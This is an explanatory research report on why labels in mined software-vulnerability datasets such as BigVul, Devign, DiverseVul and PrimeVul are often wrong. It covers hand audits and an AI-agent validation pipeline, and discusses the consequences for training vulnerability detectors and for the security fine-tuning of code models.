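# Noisy labels in mined vulnerability datasets and the safety fine-tuning of code models

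## How does a bug fix become a training label?

A mined vulnerability dataset is a large collection of code in which each piece is labeled "vulnerable" or "secure". Software derives the labels from the change history of public projects, and nobody checks most of them. Researchers use the data to train detectors, which are models that judge whether code contains a security flaw, and to train code-writing models to produce safer code. Audits have found many of the labels wrong. These errors are called label noise, and their effects depend on how the labels are produced.

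Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository, which stores every past version. A developer saves a change to the code as a commit, which has an identifier (the hash), a short message and a list of the lines removed and added (the diff). The code is divided into functions, named blocks that each carry out one task. A commit may change one function or hundreds. A commit that repairs a security flaw is called a vulnerability-fixing commit.

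Two public catalogues connect these commits to known flaws. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each reported vulnerability its own identifier, such as CVE-2017-6435 for a flaw that developers fixed by adding one missing check. The CWE list (Common Weakness Enumeration) sorts flaws by kind. CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script ends up inside a web page, and CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a database command. The US standards agency NIST maintains the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes the CVE records with a description, a severity score, a CWE category and a set of links. For open-source software, those links sometimes include one to the commit that fixed the flaw, which automatic labelling depends on.

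### From a CVE record to a labelled function

Most datasets of real-world vulnerabilities follow the same recipe, as Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, point out. The collection tool that Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021), in *CVEfixes*, released is a clear example of the steps:

1. The tool downloads every CVE record from the NVD and drops those without a link to a fix.
2. For each remaining record, it copies the project's repository and finds the fixing commit by its hash.
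3. It extracts every file and function that the commit changed, once as it stood before the commit and once as it stood after.
4. It stores both versions in a database, next to the CVE identifier and the CWE category.

Anyone who trains a model on these bug fixes treats each changed function as vulnerable before the fix and secure after it. These mined labels come from the commit history alone.

One small fix, which He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, use as an illustration, involves a Python function that prepares text for a web page. The text may come from a stranger and may contain a malicious script. Before the fix, the function took the text as it was:

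`content = await self.content`

The fix passes the text through a routine that makes any script in it harmless:

`content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)`

The rest of the function stayed the same. Under the recipe, the old version becomes a "vulnerable" example and the new version a "secure" one, and both labels are right in this case.

Most "secure" examples, however, are functions that the fix did not change. *DIVERSEVUL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) labels every unchanged function in the fixed files as secure, along with the fixed versions of the vulnerable functions. Its dataset holds 18,945 vulnerable functions and 330,492 secure ones, so the fixed versions can make up only a small part of the secure group. In the full versions of Ouchebara and Dupont's VulSpot dataset, unchanged functions make up 92 to 93% of the secure examples. These functions count as secure because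 no fix has changed them yet, although no one has examined them for flaws.

The "vulnerable" labels also rest on the assumption that a fixing commit changes only functions that were vulnerable. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) state this assumption in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. But developers often do other work in the same commit, and the number of labels then depends on how much they edited. The first release of CVEfixes has 50,322 function records from 5,495 commits. GeniXCMS, a content management system, accounts for 14,235 of those records, more than a quarter, although it is not among the ten projects with the most CVEs or the most fixing commits.

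The recipe is appealing because it avoids expert labour, which is expensive even in modest amounts. Bhandari and colleagues put a full collection run at up to 15 hours of computer time. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier dataset for which four professional security researchers sorted 48,687 commits into those that fixed a vulnerability and those that did not. The work took about 600 person-hours, or roughly 44 seconds per commit for two rounds of labelling. The researchers labelled only whole commits, and each changed function inherited the label of its commit.

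### The main datasets

Seven datasets appear repeatedly in research on this subject. They differ mainly in how their makers found the fixing commits and how much checking they did afterward.

Devign searched commit messages for terms such as "injection" before the manual sorting. It covered four large projects written in C, and Zhou and colleagues released the data for two of them, the media library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Its non-vulnerable examples come from commits that fixed no vulnerability, whereas the standard recipe takes them from the repaired versions and from untouched code.

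BigVul, CrossVul and CVEfixes all start from CVE records. *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes BigVul, a collection of 3,754 vulnerabilities from 348 projects. *CrossVul* (Nikitopoulos, Dritsa and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 40 languages but labels whole files, 13,738 of them vulnerable and the same number patched. Later users have had to split those files into functions themselves.

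For DiverseVul, Chen and colleagues used, instead of the NVD, two websites where developers and security analysts discuss flaws. These discussions mention commits that introduced a flaw as well as commits that fixed it. The team therefore discarded commits that appeared next to phrases such as "first included", and manually checked every commit that changed ten or more functions.

The last two datasets are attempts to improve on the labels in the earlier ones. To build the SVEN dataset, named after their training method, He and Vechev manually reviewed commits from BigVul, CrossVul and a Python collection and kept 803 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. Ding and colleagues merged BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul into PrimeVul and applied two stricter rules. Under the first, a function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one that a security-related commit changed. Under the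 second, it counts if the NVD description mentions it by name, or mentions its file and the commit changed no other function there. They discarded commits in which no function met either rule.

| Dataset | Year | Languages | Functions labelled vulnerable | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 2019 | C | 11,888 (public part) | Keyword search, then commits sorted by hand |
| BigVul | 2020 | C/C++ | 11,823 | Fixing commits linked from CVE records |
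| CrossVul | 2021 | More than 40 | 6,884 (C/C++ part) | Fixing commits linked from CVE records; labels by file |
| CVEfixes | 2021 | 27 | 8,932 (C/C++ part) | Fixing commits linked from CVE records |
| DiverseVul | 2023 | C/C++ | 18,945 | Fixing commits linked from two security issue websites |
| SVEN | 2023 | Python, C/C++ | 803 | Fixes from earlier datasets, checked by hand |
| PrimeVul | 2024 | C/C++ | 6,968 | Four earlier datasets under stricter rules |

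The counts for the first five rows come from a comparison by Chen and colleagues, who used a 2022 update of CVEfixes. The datasets in these rows overlap because several teams mined the same records. When Chen and colleagues merged DiverseVul with five older datasets and removed duplicates, only 10,845 of DiverseVul's 18,945 vulnerable functions were new.

### What the labels are for

The oldest use of these labels is to train vulnerability detectors. Zhou and colleagues write the task as a set of pairs (cᵢ, yᵢ), where cᵢ is a function and yᵢ is its label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for not. Training looks for the model f that minimizes the sum of the losses L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ), plus a term that keeps the model simple. The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the label. The labels are the only information about security in that sum, so the model cannot distinguish a wrong label from a right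 one.

This framing is common. *Direction for Detection*, by Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, surveyed 87 highly cited papers that propose machine-learning detectors. In 75 of them the model gives a yes-or-no answer, and in 55 it takes a single function as input and judges it as a whole. The Devign dataset, in its original form or as part of the CodeXGLUE benchmark collection, appears in 27 of the papers, and BigVul appears in 17. Faults in a few datasets can therefore affect a large share of the published results.

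A second use is to train models that write code. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is meant to make a model's behaviour less harmful, for instance by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. This report concerns a narrower form, security fine-tuning, which is meant to make a code model write secure code. Pairs from fixing commits suit this purpose because they show the same function with and without the flaw. He and Vechev used their 803 pairs to steer code models towards the repaired versions, and they list "AI Safety" among their paper's keywords.

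The same pairs can also train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning so that the other model shifts towards answers that score well. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between a better and a worse answer. A repaired function and its flawed predecessor form such a comparison, and collecting them takes almost no effort. If the label is wrong, the comparison may favour the less secure function or reward a difference that has no bearing on security.

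### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers use three scores to test a detector. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable. A detector flags 40 functions, 20 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 20 out of 40, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the detector found: 20 out of 50, or 40%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%.

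The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case. Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a poor guide when flaws are rare. The detector in this example judges 950 of the 1,000 functions correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have the same accuracy. Ding and colleagues object to accuracy for this reason. They also doubt F1, because it does not reflect how much of a burden false alarms are when nearly all code is sound. F1 is still the most common score in the field. Ristea and colleagues found it in 68 of the 87 papers they examined.

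All of these scores measure agreement with the labels in the test set, so they reflect the ability to find flaws only to the extent that those labels are correct.

### A changing supply of records

Only a small part of the CVE list reaches a dataset. Ouchebara and Dupont downloaded all 404,454 records in the NVD for VulSpot, and 30,773 of them (under 8%) had a link tagged as a patch that led to a commit on GitHub or the Linux kernel's own server. This share depends on how well someone has filled in each record, a task NIST calls enrichment.

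That work has not kept up with the number of submissions. Submissions to the CVE list rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST announced that it would prioritise records for enrichment according to risk (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *VULVALIDATE*). As a result, mined datasets will probably have uneven coverage. A low-priority flaw may have a good fix, but a collection tool that relies on tagged links will miss it if the link is untagged. A record without a CWE category is also of little use for training a model to name the kind of flaw.

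AI tools add to the number of known flaws, in part by helping with fuzzing, which runs a program on generated inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing normally requires hours of manual preparation for each target. Zhang and Chen cite a report by Google that AI-written preparation code had led to the discovery of 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 2024. Flaws found this way enter the datasets like any others, once someone fixes them and a CVE record links to the commit.

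The largest shift so far comes from the Linux kernel, which in February 2024 gained the authority to assign CVE identifiers to its own flaws and has since issued thousands a year. The kernel already accounted for 973 of the 5,365 CVEs (about 18%) in the first release of CVEfixes. In VulSpot, which runs to October 2026, it supplies 75.1% of the 15,932 vulnerable C/C++ functions.

A detector trained on such a collection sees mostly kernel code, and detection skill transfers poorly between projects. Chen and colleagues found that a model's F1 fell from 49% on projects seen in training to 9.4% on unseen projects. Ouchebara and Dupont offer a version of VulSpot that caps the number of recent kernel CVEs. The cap lowers the kernel's share to 29.7% but leaves only 5,629 vulnerable C/C++ functions, about a third of the original number.

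## Why does the recipe produce wrong labels?

A mined label is right only if the recipe's assumptions hold. The commit has to repair a security flaw, and every function it changes has to have contained that flaw. The functions it leaves alone have to be safe, and the dataset has to store each function whole. Audits have found exceptions to all four assumptions.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and recorded the cause of each wrong label:

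| Cause | BigVul (61 wrong labels) | Devign (50 wrong labels) | DiverseVul (35 wrong labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit fixed no vulnerability | 21% | 54% | 3% |
| Function changed only to fit the fix | 48% | 38% | 66% |
| Unrelated change in a real fix | 31% | 8% | 31% |

### Commits that fix no vulnerability

Some collections, such as VUDENC, the Python collection that went into the SVEN dataset, find their commits by searching commit messages for keywords. VUDENC lists one commit as a fix for a path traversal flaw (CWE-22), in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. The commit matched because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix". When He and Vechev read the commit, they found that it only changes a directory name in a list of the folders that hold the Linux kernel's licence texts. The recipe labels the code with the old directory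 name as vulnerable and the code with the new name as fixed.

More than half of the wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found in Devign come from commits of this sort, which they blame on the keyword search. But security researchers also sorted Devign's commits by hand, and they evidently let many irrelevant ones through because they worked quickly.

A link from a CVE record is better evidence than a keyword that a commit fixes a vulnerability, but the linked commit can also be the wrong one. Chen and colleagues noticed that many of BigVul's commits from Chromium and Android had nothing to do with fixing vulnerabilities. DiverseVul, which relies on discussions among developers and security analysts, had only one such case in the sample.

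### Real fixes with other work in them

Many commits that repair a flaw also contain unrelated edits, and these are called tangled commits. One example from yara, a tool for identifying malware, appears in both CrossVul and BigVul. The commit fixes a vulnerability and, according to its message, also refactors a function, meaning it reorganises the code without changing what it does. One edit replaces a call to `IS_WORD_CHAR` with a call to `_yr_re_is_word_char`. This edit is irrelevant to security, but a model that compares the two versions cannot distinguish it from the fix. Other unrelated edits are even smaller. Risse and colleagues found functions labelled "vulnerable" because a developer had removed some whitespace or added a comment.

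He and Vechev also rejected some fixes whose labels were correct. For example, one commit in tcpdump, a program that captures network traffic, repairs an out-of-bounds read (the program reads memory beyond the end of its data) by adding a check called `ND_TCHECK_16BITS`. This commit would pass an audit of label accuracy, but the check exists only in tcpdump, so the fix is a poor example for a model that is supposed to write secure code in other projects.

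### Four labels from one commit

A flaw in Zstandard (zstd), Facebook's compression library, shows how a tangled commit produces wrong labels. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-11922 Detail*, versions before 1.3.8 could let an attacker write past the end of the output buffer, the block of memory reserved for the compressed data, if the buffer was smaller than the recommended size. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-11922* (2019), links to commit 3e5cdf1, which changes four functions. BigVul labels all four vulnerable.

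Zhang and Chen had an AI agent rebuild the library from before and after the commit, then attack both versions. Only one of the four edits changes what the program does. The other three add debug messages, which help developers follow a program as it runs.

The flaw arises when zstd writes three tables into the output buffer, one after another. In a later copy of the source code on Hackage, a software package archive, `ZSTD_compressSequences_internal` calls `ZSTD_buildCTable` once per table and passes it the amount of space left. When a table would hold only one repeated value, `ZSTD_buildCTable` can store it as a single byte, but before the fix it didn't check that any space remained. If the first two tables filled the buffer exactly, zstd wrote the third table's byte just past the end.

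The agent needed three attempts to show this. The first produced an out-of-bounds write, but the agent's own test code had caused it without running any of the library, so it did not count. In the second, the agent tried 19 compression levels and 40 kinds of input, looking for a buffer size that the second table would fill exactly. The third used an input that made zstd choose the single-byte form for the third table when no space was left. The old version then wrote one byte directly after a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned a buffer-too-small error on the same input. AddressSanitizer, a tool that monitors a program's memory accesses, located the write inside `ZSTD_buildCTable`. Without such a tool, the old version would not have crashed or reported an error.

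| Function | What the commit changed | What happened in the test | BigVul's "vulnerable" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ZSTD_buildCTable` | Added a check for remaining space | Wrote past the buffer before the fix, returned an error after it | Right |
| `ZSTD_compressSequences_internal` | Added debug messages | Ran 12 times in each version, with no fault of its own | Wrong |
| `ZSTD_encodeSequences` | Added debug messages | Ran 3 times in each version, without a fault | Wrong |
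| `ZSTD_encodeSequences_body` | Added debug messages | Ran 3 times in each version, without a fault | Wrong |

A function that runs without a fault may still be unsafe, since a different input could break it. The content of the edits is stronger evidence against the three labels, because a debug message cannot repair an overflow. These functions may have flaws of their own, but this commit gives no reason to think so.

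`ZSTD_compressSequences_internal` is the one debatable case, because it calls `ZSTD_buildCTable` with no space left. Zhang and Chen reject its label, arguing that appearing in the chain of calls is not enough to make a function vulnerable. According to Risse and colleagues, an earlier audit by Croft and colleagues could accept a "vulnerable" label on a function that merely calls a vulnerable one. BigVul therefore has one correct label out of four under the strict definition and arguably two under the looser one.

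The flaw's category is also doubtful. The NVD describes it as a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, and Zhang and Chen report that it was assigned CWE-362, the category for race conditions. But their agent triggered the flaw without any race. A copy of the record in another database, GCVE's *CVE-2019-11922* (2019), lists CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write, which matches the test result. A model trained to name the weakness would learn a different answer depending on which database the dataset's makers used.

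### Flaws that involve several functions

The extra edits in the zstd commit were unrelated to the flaw, but a fix often requires changes to functions that were not vulnerable. For example, if developers fix a buffer overflow by adding a parameter for the buffer's size to a function, they must also change every function that calls it to supply that size. The recipe then labels all of those callers vulnerable. Edits like these are the most common cause of wrong labels in BigVul and DiverseVul.

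Developers also sometimes repair a different line from the one where the program fails. Risse and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which the repair and the failure were in different functions for about a quarter of the flaws. In one BigVul entry audited by Zhang and Chen, the labelled function is `ipow` but the fault occurs in `print_object`. In a PrimeVul entry, the program fails in a calling function before the dangerous input reaches the labelled function.

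Some vulnerabilities are spread across several functions, as was the case for 10% of the DiverseVul functions that Chen and colleagues sampled. They counted these labels as wrong, but another auditor could reasonably accept them, since each function contributes to the vulnerability.

This disagreement comes from judging functions one at a time. One TensorFlow function in DiverseVul divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero (CVE-2021-29599). If every caller checked the number first, the same code would be harmless. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 functions in their sample as vulnerable, and in every case a reader needed information from outside the function to see the flaw. Where a check could go either in a function or in its caller, they counted only the called function as vulnerable. This convention is sensible, but a different one would change the labels even if the code stayed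 the same.

### Functions that are only assumed to be secure

Nobody has examined most of the functions labelled "secure", so some of them may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities, as Ouchebara and Dupont point out. The number of these errors is hard to estimate because an auditor would have to search each function for every kind of flaw, with no fix to show where to look.

Repaired versions can also be mislabeled, because repairs can fail. Zhang and Chen describe a DiverseVul function that overflows both before and after its supposed fix, so the "secure" half of the pair is still vulnerable. Their agent at first rejected the function's "vulnerable" label, but human reviewers disagreed.

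A repaired function can also contain a second flaw, which makes its "secure" label wrong. One version of VulSpot contains only vulnerable functions and their repaired counterparts. In its C/C++ part, later fixes for other CVEs changed 9% of the repaired functions again. Some of these functions presumably still contained a flaw after the first repair, but the later commits may also include unrelated changes, so 9% is not a measured error rate.

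Some functions are labelled both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. Ouchebara and Dupont flagged 4,682 such functions in VulSpot. Typically, developers had later reversed a fix, or someone had copied the unrepaired function elsewhere. Conflicts become more common when researchers combine datasets. Across BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, Zhang and Chen found 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable, ignoring comments and spacing. Of these, 2,707 (10.5%) also appeared as non-vulnerable, mostly in a different dataset. If a function's text alone is supposed to determine its label, at least one label in each conflict must be wrong. If the label depends on the surrounding program, as with the TensorFlow function, the two labels could both be right in their original programs, but a model given only the function lacks that context.

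### Functions with missing code

Software cuts each function out of a larger file, and sometimes it cuts in the wrong place. One BigVul entry contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function. The invalid memory access is in the missing part, and the lines that remain compile and run without a problem. The label is therefore correct for the original function but wrong for the text the model receives. A reviewer who reads only the original commit would miss this error, because the commit does repair a flaw in the named function.

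### Fixes that leave no faulty line to mark

Some datasets also record which lines of a function contain the flaw, so that a model can learn to locate it. They usually label the lines that the fix deleted or modified. This works poorly when the original mistake was leaving code out.

In CVE-2017-6435, for example, the old code copied data using a pointer without checking that the pointer was valid. The developers added the check and left the copying instruction unchanged. Because the diff adds lines but deletes none, the recipe labels the function vulnerable without marking any line as the cause. A person would mark the copying instruction, because it uses the unchecked pointer.

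Additive fixes, which only add code, account for 32.6% of the vulnerable C/C++ functions in VulSpot. If the makers had used the diff alone, 27.3% of all vulnerable C/C++ functions would have had an empty location and another 5.9% a wrong one. For example, when developers move an old line inside a new `if` block, the diff shows the line as modified even though only its indentation changed. Ouchebara and Dupont found that users of earlier datasets often drop functions with empty locations or, worse, count them as having no vulnerable line.

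He and Vechev met a similar difficulty when they trained a model to write safer code. Their method divides a program into tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes. Each token gets a mask of 1 if the fix changed it and 0 otherwise, and the part of the training that teaches security uses only tokens with a mask of 1. In the web-page example from the previous section, the fix only inserts a call to `markupsafe.escape`. If the mask covers only the changed characters, every token in the unsafe version gets a 0, and the model learns almost nothing from it about what insecure code looks like. For unsafe versions, they therefore gave a 1 to every token on a changed line. This works for the web-page example, where the fix modifies an existing line, but not for a fix that only adds new lines.

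### Why more data does not cancel the errors

Machine-learning systems can tolerate a good deal of random error. Suppose every label has the same probability *r* of being wrong, whatever the code looks like. If a share *p* of some kind of function is truly vulnerable, the share labelled vulnerable will be

*r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*.

With *r* = 0.2, functions that are never vulnerable get the "vulnerable" label 20% of the time, and functions that are always vulnerable get it 80% of the time. The gap is narrower than it would be with correct labels, but the order is the same. As long as *r* is below one half, a model that sees enough examples can still learn which kind is more dangerous.

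Label noise in mined data is systematic, meaning that the probability of an error depends on the code. For example, developers may often edit a certain group of safe functions during security repairs, perhaps because many other functions call them. If 70% of these functions are wrongly labeled vulnerable, a model trained on them will learn that such functions are usually vulnerable, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

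Several patterns suggest that the noise in these datasets is of this kind. The irrelevant commits in BigVul cluster in Chromium and Android, so a model could learn to associate the vocabulary of those projects with vulnerabilities. The causes of error also depend on how the commits were collected. Commits that fix no vulnerability are common in Devign, which began with a keyword search, and rare in DiverseVul. How often locations are missing depends on the type of flaw. In VulSpot, additive fixes account for 42.3% of memory leaks, which are usually repaired by adding an instruction that releases the memory, but only 18.5% of integer overflows. A model trained without the functions that have additive fixes would see too few examples of some of the most common weaknesses in C and C++.

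An experiment by Risse and colleagues shows how easily a model can exploit such patterns. They trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word appeared in a function, without word order or code structure, and it scored about as well as the best published detectors. The experiment does not separate wrong labels from right ones, and word counts could also predict correct labels if some projects have more flaws than others. But a test set made with the same recipe as the training set contains the same kinds of error, so a model that has learned to reproduce those errors scores higher.

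## How many of the labels are wrong?

Estimates of label accuracy, the share of checked labels that auditors accepted as correct, differ widely even for a single dataset. They range from 25% to 54% for BigVul's "vulnerable" labels and from 24% to 80% for Devign's. Most audits covered 100 functions or fewer per dataset, and the auditors disagreed about what makes a label correct.

### Four audits by hand

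In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) sampled 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of them judged every function separately and then settled their disagreements. They read the available description of the flaw and the fixing commit, and accepted a label if the changed lines in the function were relevant to that flaw. They did not assess whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, and they counted doubtful cases as correct.

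By this standard, 20% of the "vulnerable" labels in Devign, 45.7% in BigVul and 71.4% in D2A were wrong. D2A's labels come from a static analyser, a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it. D2A treats a function as vulnerable if a warning about it disappeared after a bug fix, but more than 97% of the warnings had the analyser's lowest reliability rating. The auditors found no wrong labels in the last dataset, Juliet, which consists of artificial programs with deliberately planted flaws rather than real-world code.

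Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard when they audited their own dataset, DiverseVul, and three older ones. They accepted a label only if the function contained the whole flaw, so they rejected functions that contained part of a flaw or merely called a vulnerable function. They found that 60% of 50 functions from DiverseVul met this standard, compared with only 36% of another 50 drawn from BigVul, CrossVul and CVEfixes combined.

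Their figures for label accuracy in the three older datasets are 25% for BigVul, 47.8% for CrossVul and 51.7% for CVEfixes. Later papers often repeat these numbers, which are based on very few functions. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 32, 23 and 29 functions, which add up to more than 50 because the datasets overlap. BigVul's 25% would then mean 8 correct labels out of 32, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 13% to 42%.

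Ding and colleagues applied the same standard to 50 functions from each of several further datasets, usually with three annotators and a majority vote. They accepted 94% of the labels in SVEN, whose makers had checked every pair by hand, but only 24% in Devign. They also audited their own dataset, PrimeVul, and found that labels were 86% accurate under the rule that accepts a function if it is the only one the commit changed, and 92% accurate under the rule that relies on the NVD description. For BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul they reprinted the earlier figures, so the two papers provide only one measurement of those datasets.

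The high scores for PrimeVul are self-reported. *CleanVul* (2024), a dataset of 8,198 functions built from commits filtered by a language model, also reports its own accuracy, with 90.6% of labels correct.

Risse and colleagues took larger samples of 100 functions each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently examined all 300 functions, with a limit of 15 minutes per function, and the work took more than 150 hours. They accepted a label if the function was the source of a real vulnerability that the commit fixed. They confirmed the labels of 39 functions in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul, and reached no decision on three of the Devign functions.

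### Functions that nobody can judge alone

A reader could not have recognised any of Risse and colleagues' 151 confirmed flaws from the function's text alone. The two researchers agreed on 98% of these judgements before discussing them.

Most of the missing information was in other functions or in the values that callers pass. For example, one BigVul function can write past the end of a buffer (CVE-2019-14816), depending on what another function, `cfg80211_find_vendor_ie`, returns. A reader who cannot see the code of `cfg80211_find_vendor_ie` cannot tell whether the overflow can happen. Other flaws depended on how the program defines a data type, on global settings, or on the state of the user's computer.

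Functions labelled secure have the same problem in reverse. The researchers took 90 of them and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82. One was `HTTP_Clone`, which DiverseVul labels secure because nobody has reported a flaw in it. In the invented program, it follows an invalid pointer and crashes. These results show that the text of the 82 functions is compatible with either label. They don't show that any of the labels is wrong, because the programs are invented.

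A detector given only the function can make a reasonable prediction, because an unchecked division is riskier than a checked one wherever it appears, but it cannot determine for certain whether the function is vulnerable.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a large benchmark built from patches in which roughly one CVE in six has a label that nobody can reliably recover from the supplied code. That is a lower proportion of undecidable cases than Risse and colleagues found, but they counted functions rather than CVEs, so the two figures are hard to compare directly.

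Missing context also makes a model's answers harder to interpret. According to *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a language model that sees too little of a program may report a repaired version as vulnerable. It may also guess the right label while pointing to irrelevant code, and the test counts that answer as a success.

### An audit that attacked the code

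All four teams judged labels by reading. Running the program and making it fail would give stronger evidence. Nong and colleagues rank the evidence for a vulnerability by how much it proves. A "vulnerable" label only records that someone asserted a flaw, and a patch shows that a developer changed the code to address one. A working exploit demonstrates that the bad behaviour can occur, at least in the environment where someone tested it.

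However, working exploits are scarce. Nong and colleagues cite an estimate that 78.9% of CVEs have no public exploit. They also mention a benchmark whose makers went through 448 CVEs and ended up with 23 cases that had a working exploit.

Zhang and Chen used AI agents to produce this evidence on a large scale. Their system, VulValidate, is the one that tested the four zstd functions in the previous section. They applied it to every function labelled vulnerable in their copies of BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, 35,849 in total. The agent was the model Claude Opus 5.0, running in the coding tool Claude Code. It worked through six stages for each label:

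1. It finds the fixing commit and rebuilds the program as it stood just before, with the compiler and libraries of the time. It also checks that the dataset's copy of the function is complete.
2. It reads the fix and the surrounding code, then writes a plan that states the suspected cause, the conditions an attacker would need, and the tool that could detect the failure.
3. It attacks the old version repeatedly. After each attempt it checks whether the program reached the function, whether the suspect line ran, and whether anything went wrong, and it adjusts the next attempt accordingly.
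4. It runs the successful attack on the old and the repaired version under the same conditions.
5. It packages the code, inputs and logs, and repeats the experiment in a clean environment.
6. It assigns one of four outcomes.

The comparison in stage 4 has a simple form:

`y_old = O(d[f_old], x, e)` and `y_fixed = O(d[f_fixed], x, e)`

Here *f* is the function, *d* the program that calls it, *x* the attacking input and *e* the environment. *O* is the oracle, which decides whether a result counts as a flaw, such as a tool that monitors memory accesses. If only the old version fails, the repair evidently matters, but this doesn't show which function was at fault, because the commit may have changed several. The agent must also establish how the input reached the labelled function, what that function did wrong, and how this led to the failure.

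The outcome is "confirmed" if the agent can show that the labelled function causes a real defect, even if that defect differs from the one in the CVE record or remains after the repair. "Label correction" means that the agent rejected the label. "Attacked but undecided" means that the agent ran an attack but did not get enough evidence either way. "Not successfully measured" means that the agent never got a usable run, for instance because the old program would not build.

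Rejecting a label requires more care than confirming one, because an attack can fail simply because it was a bad attack. Zhang and Chen therefore require seven checks before a rejection:

1. The agent has kept a script that repeats the test, with its complete logs and exit codes.
2. The labelled function actually ran.
3. The agent has saved an input or condition aimed at the suspected flaw.
4. The oracle is capable of noticing that type of flaw.
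5. The agent has recorded how widely it searched and why it stopped.
6. The tested function matches the complete original.
7. The disputed line or branch ran.

Even then, the agent needs a reason from the source code, such as a check that already handles the dangerous input. Without such a reason, the label stays undecided.

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
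| Confirmed | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) | 20,510 (57.2%) |
| Label correction | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) | 6,819 (19.0%) |
| Attacked but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) | 7,981 (22.3%) |
| Not successfully measured | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) | 539 (1.5%) |
| Total | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

The totals for BigVul and PrimeVul are somewhat lower than those given earlier for these datasets, presumably because different copies are in circulation.

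If the unresolved labels were all wrong or all right, accuracy would range from 55.7% to 89.4% for DiverseVul, 40.5% to 56.6% for BigVul, and 92.2% to 98.6% for PrimeVul. Duplicates raise the overall confirmed share, because confirmed functions recur far more often than rejected ones. Counting each distinct function only once lowers that share from 57.2% to 51.3%.

To check the agent's work, Zhang and Chen reviewed 581 randomly chosen decisions. They examined the code, inputs and logs and formed their own judgement before seeing the agent's. The evidence supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 92.6% to 99% of the corrections. It contradicted 12 of the other 36 decisions and was insufficient for the remaining 24.

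This review shows that the decisions usually follow from the evidence under VulValidate's rules. It supports the rules themselves less strongly, because the reviewers helped write them. Each decision also comes from a single run of one agent, and nobody has measured how often a second run would produce the same decision.

### Why the audits disagree

| | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
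|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions checked per dataset | 70 | About 23 to 50 | 50 | 100 | All |
| BigVul | 54.3% | 25% | – | 39% | 40.5–56.6% |
| CrossVul | – | 47.8% | – | – | – |
| CVEfixes | – | 51.7% | – | – | – |
| D2A | 28.6% | – | – | – | – |
| Devign | 80% | – | 24% | 47% | – |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | – | 65% | 55.7–89.4% |
| PrimeVul | – | – | 86% and 92% | – | 92.2–98.6% |
| SVEN | – | – | 94% | – | – |

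Estimates of the share of correct labels in BigVul differ mostly because the papers define a correct label differently. Chen and colleagues rejected 15.6% of the labels in their sample because the flaw spanned several functions. Counting those labels as correct would raise their figure from 25% to about 41%, close to the 39% that Risse and colleagues found. They rejected another 9.4% because developers had changed the function only to fit the repair. Croft and colleagues would have accepted some of these, since they allowed a function that calls a vulnerable one. Accepting all of them would bring the figure to 50%, close to Croft and colleagues' 54.3%. The samples are small, so matches this close are partly luck, but the looser definitions give higher figures, as expected.

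The definition explains less of the gap for Devign. Ding and colleagues found that 18% of their Devign sample involved flaws that span several functions. In one example from QEMU, an attacker can overload the program by making it receive messages repeatedly. Ding and colleagues rejected the label on the function `qio_channel_websock_encode`, which only shifts some values. Accepting all these multi-function cases would raise their figure from 24% to 42%, near the 47% of Risse and colleagues but far below the 80% of Croft and colleagues.

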